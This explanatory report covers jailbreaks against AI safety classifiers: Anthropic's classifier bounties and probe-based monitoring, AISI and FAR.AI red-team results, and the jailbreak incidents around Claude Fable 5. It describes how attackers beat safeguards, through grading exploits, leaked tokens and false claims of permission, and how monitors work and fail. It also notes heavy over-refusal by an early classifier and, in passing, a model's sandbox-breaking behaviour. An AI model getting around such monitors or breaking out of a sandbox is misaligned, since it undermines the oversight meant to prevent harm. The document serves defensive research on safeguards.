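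About 183 people took an active part and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report managed more than five. One apparent winner benefited from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered. Anthropic paid out $95,000. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited the way it graded answers.

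However, the system that these people attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Nobody could sell a chatbot like that.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, which included kinds of attack absent from its training data, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. When they used the same improved method to cover all four kinds of weapon, refusals came to about 1.74%. The bounty hunters never attacked either version, so the evidence for both comes from the kind of fixed test that has made many other defences look stronger than they were.

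In a sample of prompts from the bounty, refusal training prevented few harmful answers, and the classifiers prevented nearly all the rest. The prompts got harmful answers 16% of the time from a model with no refusal training and 14% of the time from one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question while trying to get it through.

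### A cheaper and stronger version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that has fewer weaknesses and uses a small fraction of the compute. Its main classifier reads each reply together with the request, because a harmful reply can look innocent by itself. On its own, this change increased compute use by 50%.

They recovered the money by checking traffic in two stages. A cheap first check covers everything, and only the exchanges it flags go on to the better classifier. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

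$$c = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The first version screened all traffic with a classifier that used a third as much compute as a better one, and passed about 10% of the traffic on to the better one. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything, and most of that went to the first check. The second version replaced the first check with one that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

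The nearly free check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the chat model has already computed while writing:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$ from every layer, $w$ and $b$ are numbers set in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for one open model, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

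Each label used to train the probe describes a whole exchange, but the first sentences of a harmful answer may be harmless. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens to get $z_t$, and weight the error at each position in proportion to $e^{z_t}$. A position with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −4. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then has little effect on training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a large penalty.

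When the probe flags an exchange, the final decision combines the probe's score with the separate classifier's score, weighted almost equally. The two make different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone. An attacker has to hide the harmful content from both the classifier and the probe, which reads the target model's activations while that model writes.

Paid testers attacked each version, this time using eight target questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

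| System | Cost, with the old system at 100 | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Reply read with its request | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. The refusal rate improved less than the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests. The new system's rate is 0.05%, and the old system's was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues set it up for this comparison.

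The robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage version before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the old system, the chance would be about 12%. The data are therefore some evidence that the new classifiers are more robust than the old ones, but not enough to show that the probe made the system harder to break.

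No paid tester found a jailbreak that made either two-stage system answer all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe. A bounty with no winner is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the people most able to win may not be taking part. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The same attack got past Anthropic's classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

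### What government testers found

AISI's staff attack companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, whereas cruder jailbreaks ruin a model's reasoning.

The report's best-known figure is a 40-fold difference in the time needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. On the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

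The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is strong evidence that safeguards can get much better, but weaker evidence that they generally have. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI doesn't name them, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than improvement over time. AISI also found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

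The subject of the request matters as much as the provider. AISI usually found it much easier to jailbreak a model on subjects other than biological misuse, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. This is because a classifier trained on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons isn't designed to stop a request about an ordinary bomb. That may help explain how GAO's covert testers got attack plans from all four platforms they tried. Companies can also block requests more freely on subjects that few people have an innocent reason to ask about.

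More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the model monitoring it can't. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

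In 2026, the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking help from a new ChatGPT model. That is close to the seven hours for the previous year's better-defended model, but the two times don't show that progress has stalled, because the subjects and models differ. For the institute's latest OpenAI results, in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), the testers had the cybersecurity safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Those results therefore don't show how hard it would be to get the same help from the public version.

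An independent comparison from July 2026 found even larger gaps between providers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That floor applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack might cost less. Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the July figures may not apply to them.

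### Six months of Claude Fable

Anthropic's Fable models have the most detailed public record of any current system. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When these block a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. In the system card, which reports a developer's tests of a model, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

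Three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the news agency Europa Press reported that a security researcher had jailbroken it in less than 48 hours (*Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas*, 2026). According to the report, the aim was to extract manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes. Such reports don't establish whether the material was correct or whether the method worked on most requests.

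That same month, a jailbreak prompted the US government to restrict the model with export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it weakened defenders while a Chinese competitor took the model's place. The model was available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to the controls "in over 99% of cases".

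The 99% figure is a good result for a patch, but it measures protection against one known technique, and the next attacker will use a different one. FAR.AI's tests at the end of July are better evidence because they covered a range of attacks on the repaired model. They don't contradict the June report, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in between and because extracting some forbidden text is easier than finding a method that works reliably.

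In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though less serious or undiscovered ones may exist. Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

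The same document reports that, without the extra safeguards, the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it couldn't check. False claims of this kind were the main method of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos analysed. A product can therefore become harder to misuse in the areas its classifiers cover while the model itself becomes slightly easier to persuade.

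The current version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Mythos is for approved organisations, while Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

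Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. This is possible, because the 2026 classifiers also became more accurate and needed less compute without letting more attacks through. But a more lenient threshold can also reduce the number of blocks, and only testing Fable 5.2 with new attacks could show which explanation is right.

### What an hour of expert effort measures

A figure such as "seven hours" is the time one skilled person or team took to find the first jailbreak that worked, so it depends on who was looking. The person who found the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 system spent 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Someone defending the system could quote the larger number for the same discovery that a critic describes with the smaller one.

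The 30 hours is a guide to how quickly a talented attacker might succeed, and the 1,736 hours is closer to the total time a hired crowd would spend before someone got lucky. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, though, a novice can copy it in minutes, as AISI's experts did with the public weakness in the first of their two models.

The conditions of a test can also make an attack easier or harder than in real life. Anthropic described the design of its 2025 classifiers to the bounty hunters and told them which answers had passed. A criminal without scientific training would struggle to judge that. But the bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so people had little reason to try for better ones. A well-funded group with a particular goal might keep going for months.

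Account bans make jailbreaking harder in a way that the hours spent on an attack don't reflect. The testers of the final system made about 198,000 attempts to find one serious vulnerability. If a provider banned every account after 50 attempts, the same search would need nearly 4,000 accounts. A real attacker would need somewhat fewer, because not every attempt looks suspicious and some of the practice can be done on other models. Bans still make a long automated search much harder to carry out unnoticed, and they have little effect on an ordinary user who triggers the filter once by accident.

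Faster patching shortens the time a jailbreak stays useful. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $3,000. If it works for 300 days, the attacker pays $10 per day of use. If the provider blocks it after three days, the attacker pays $1,000 per day, even though the jailbreak was no harder to find. The dollar figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are for breaking a model once, so they leave out this running cost. AISI lists faster patching of universal jailbreaks as one reason some systems have improved.

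A provider can only patch jailbreaks it knows about, and it has little chance of noticing a good one that an attacker uses sparingly. Providers pay bounties partly to learn of such jailbreaks before anyone misuses them. In July 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that he hadn't published. Outsiders can't check this claim, but they can't safely dismiss it either, because AISI's testers had succeeded against every system they tried.

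### Models that anyone can download

None of this protects a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs it can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training. The developer also can't recall or patch copies people have already downloaded, so a weakness discovered later stays in all of them.

One possible defense is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns what an attacker would ask for. AISI's 2025 report describes early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but might not withstand further training. An attacker with the missing data and enough computing power could train the knowledge back in.

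Closed models with good safeguards therefore mostly give defenders time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, the buffer is getting shorter. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the leading open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.
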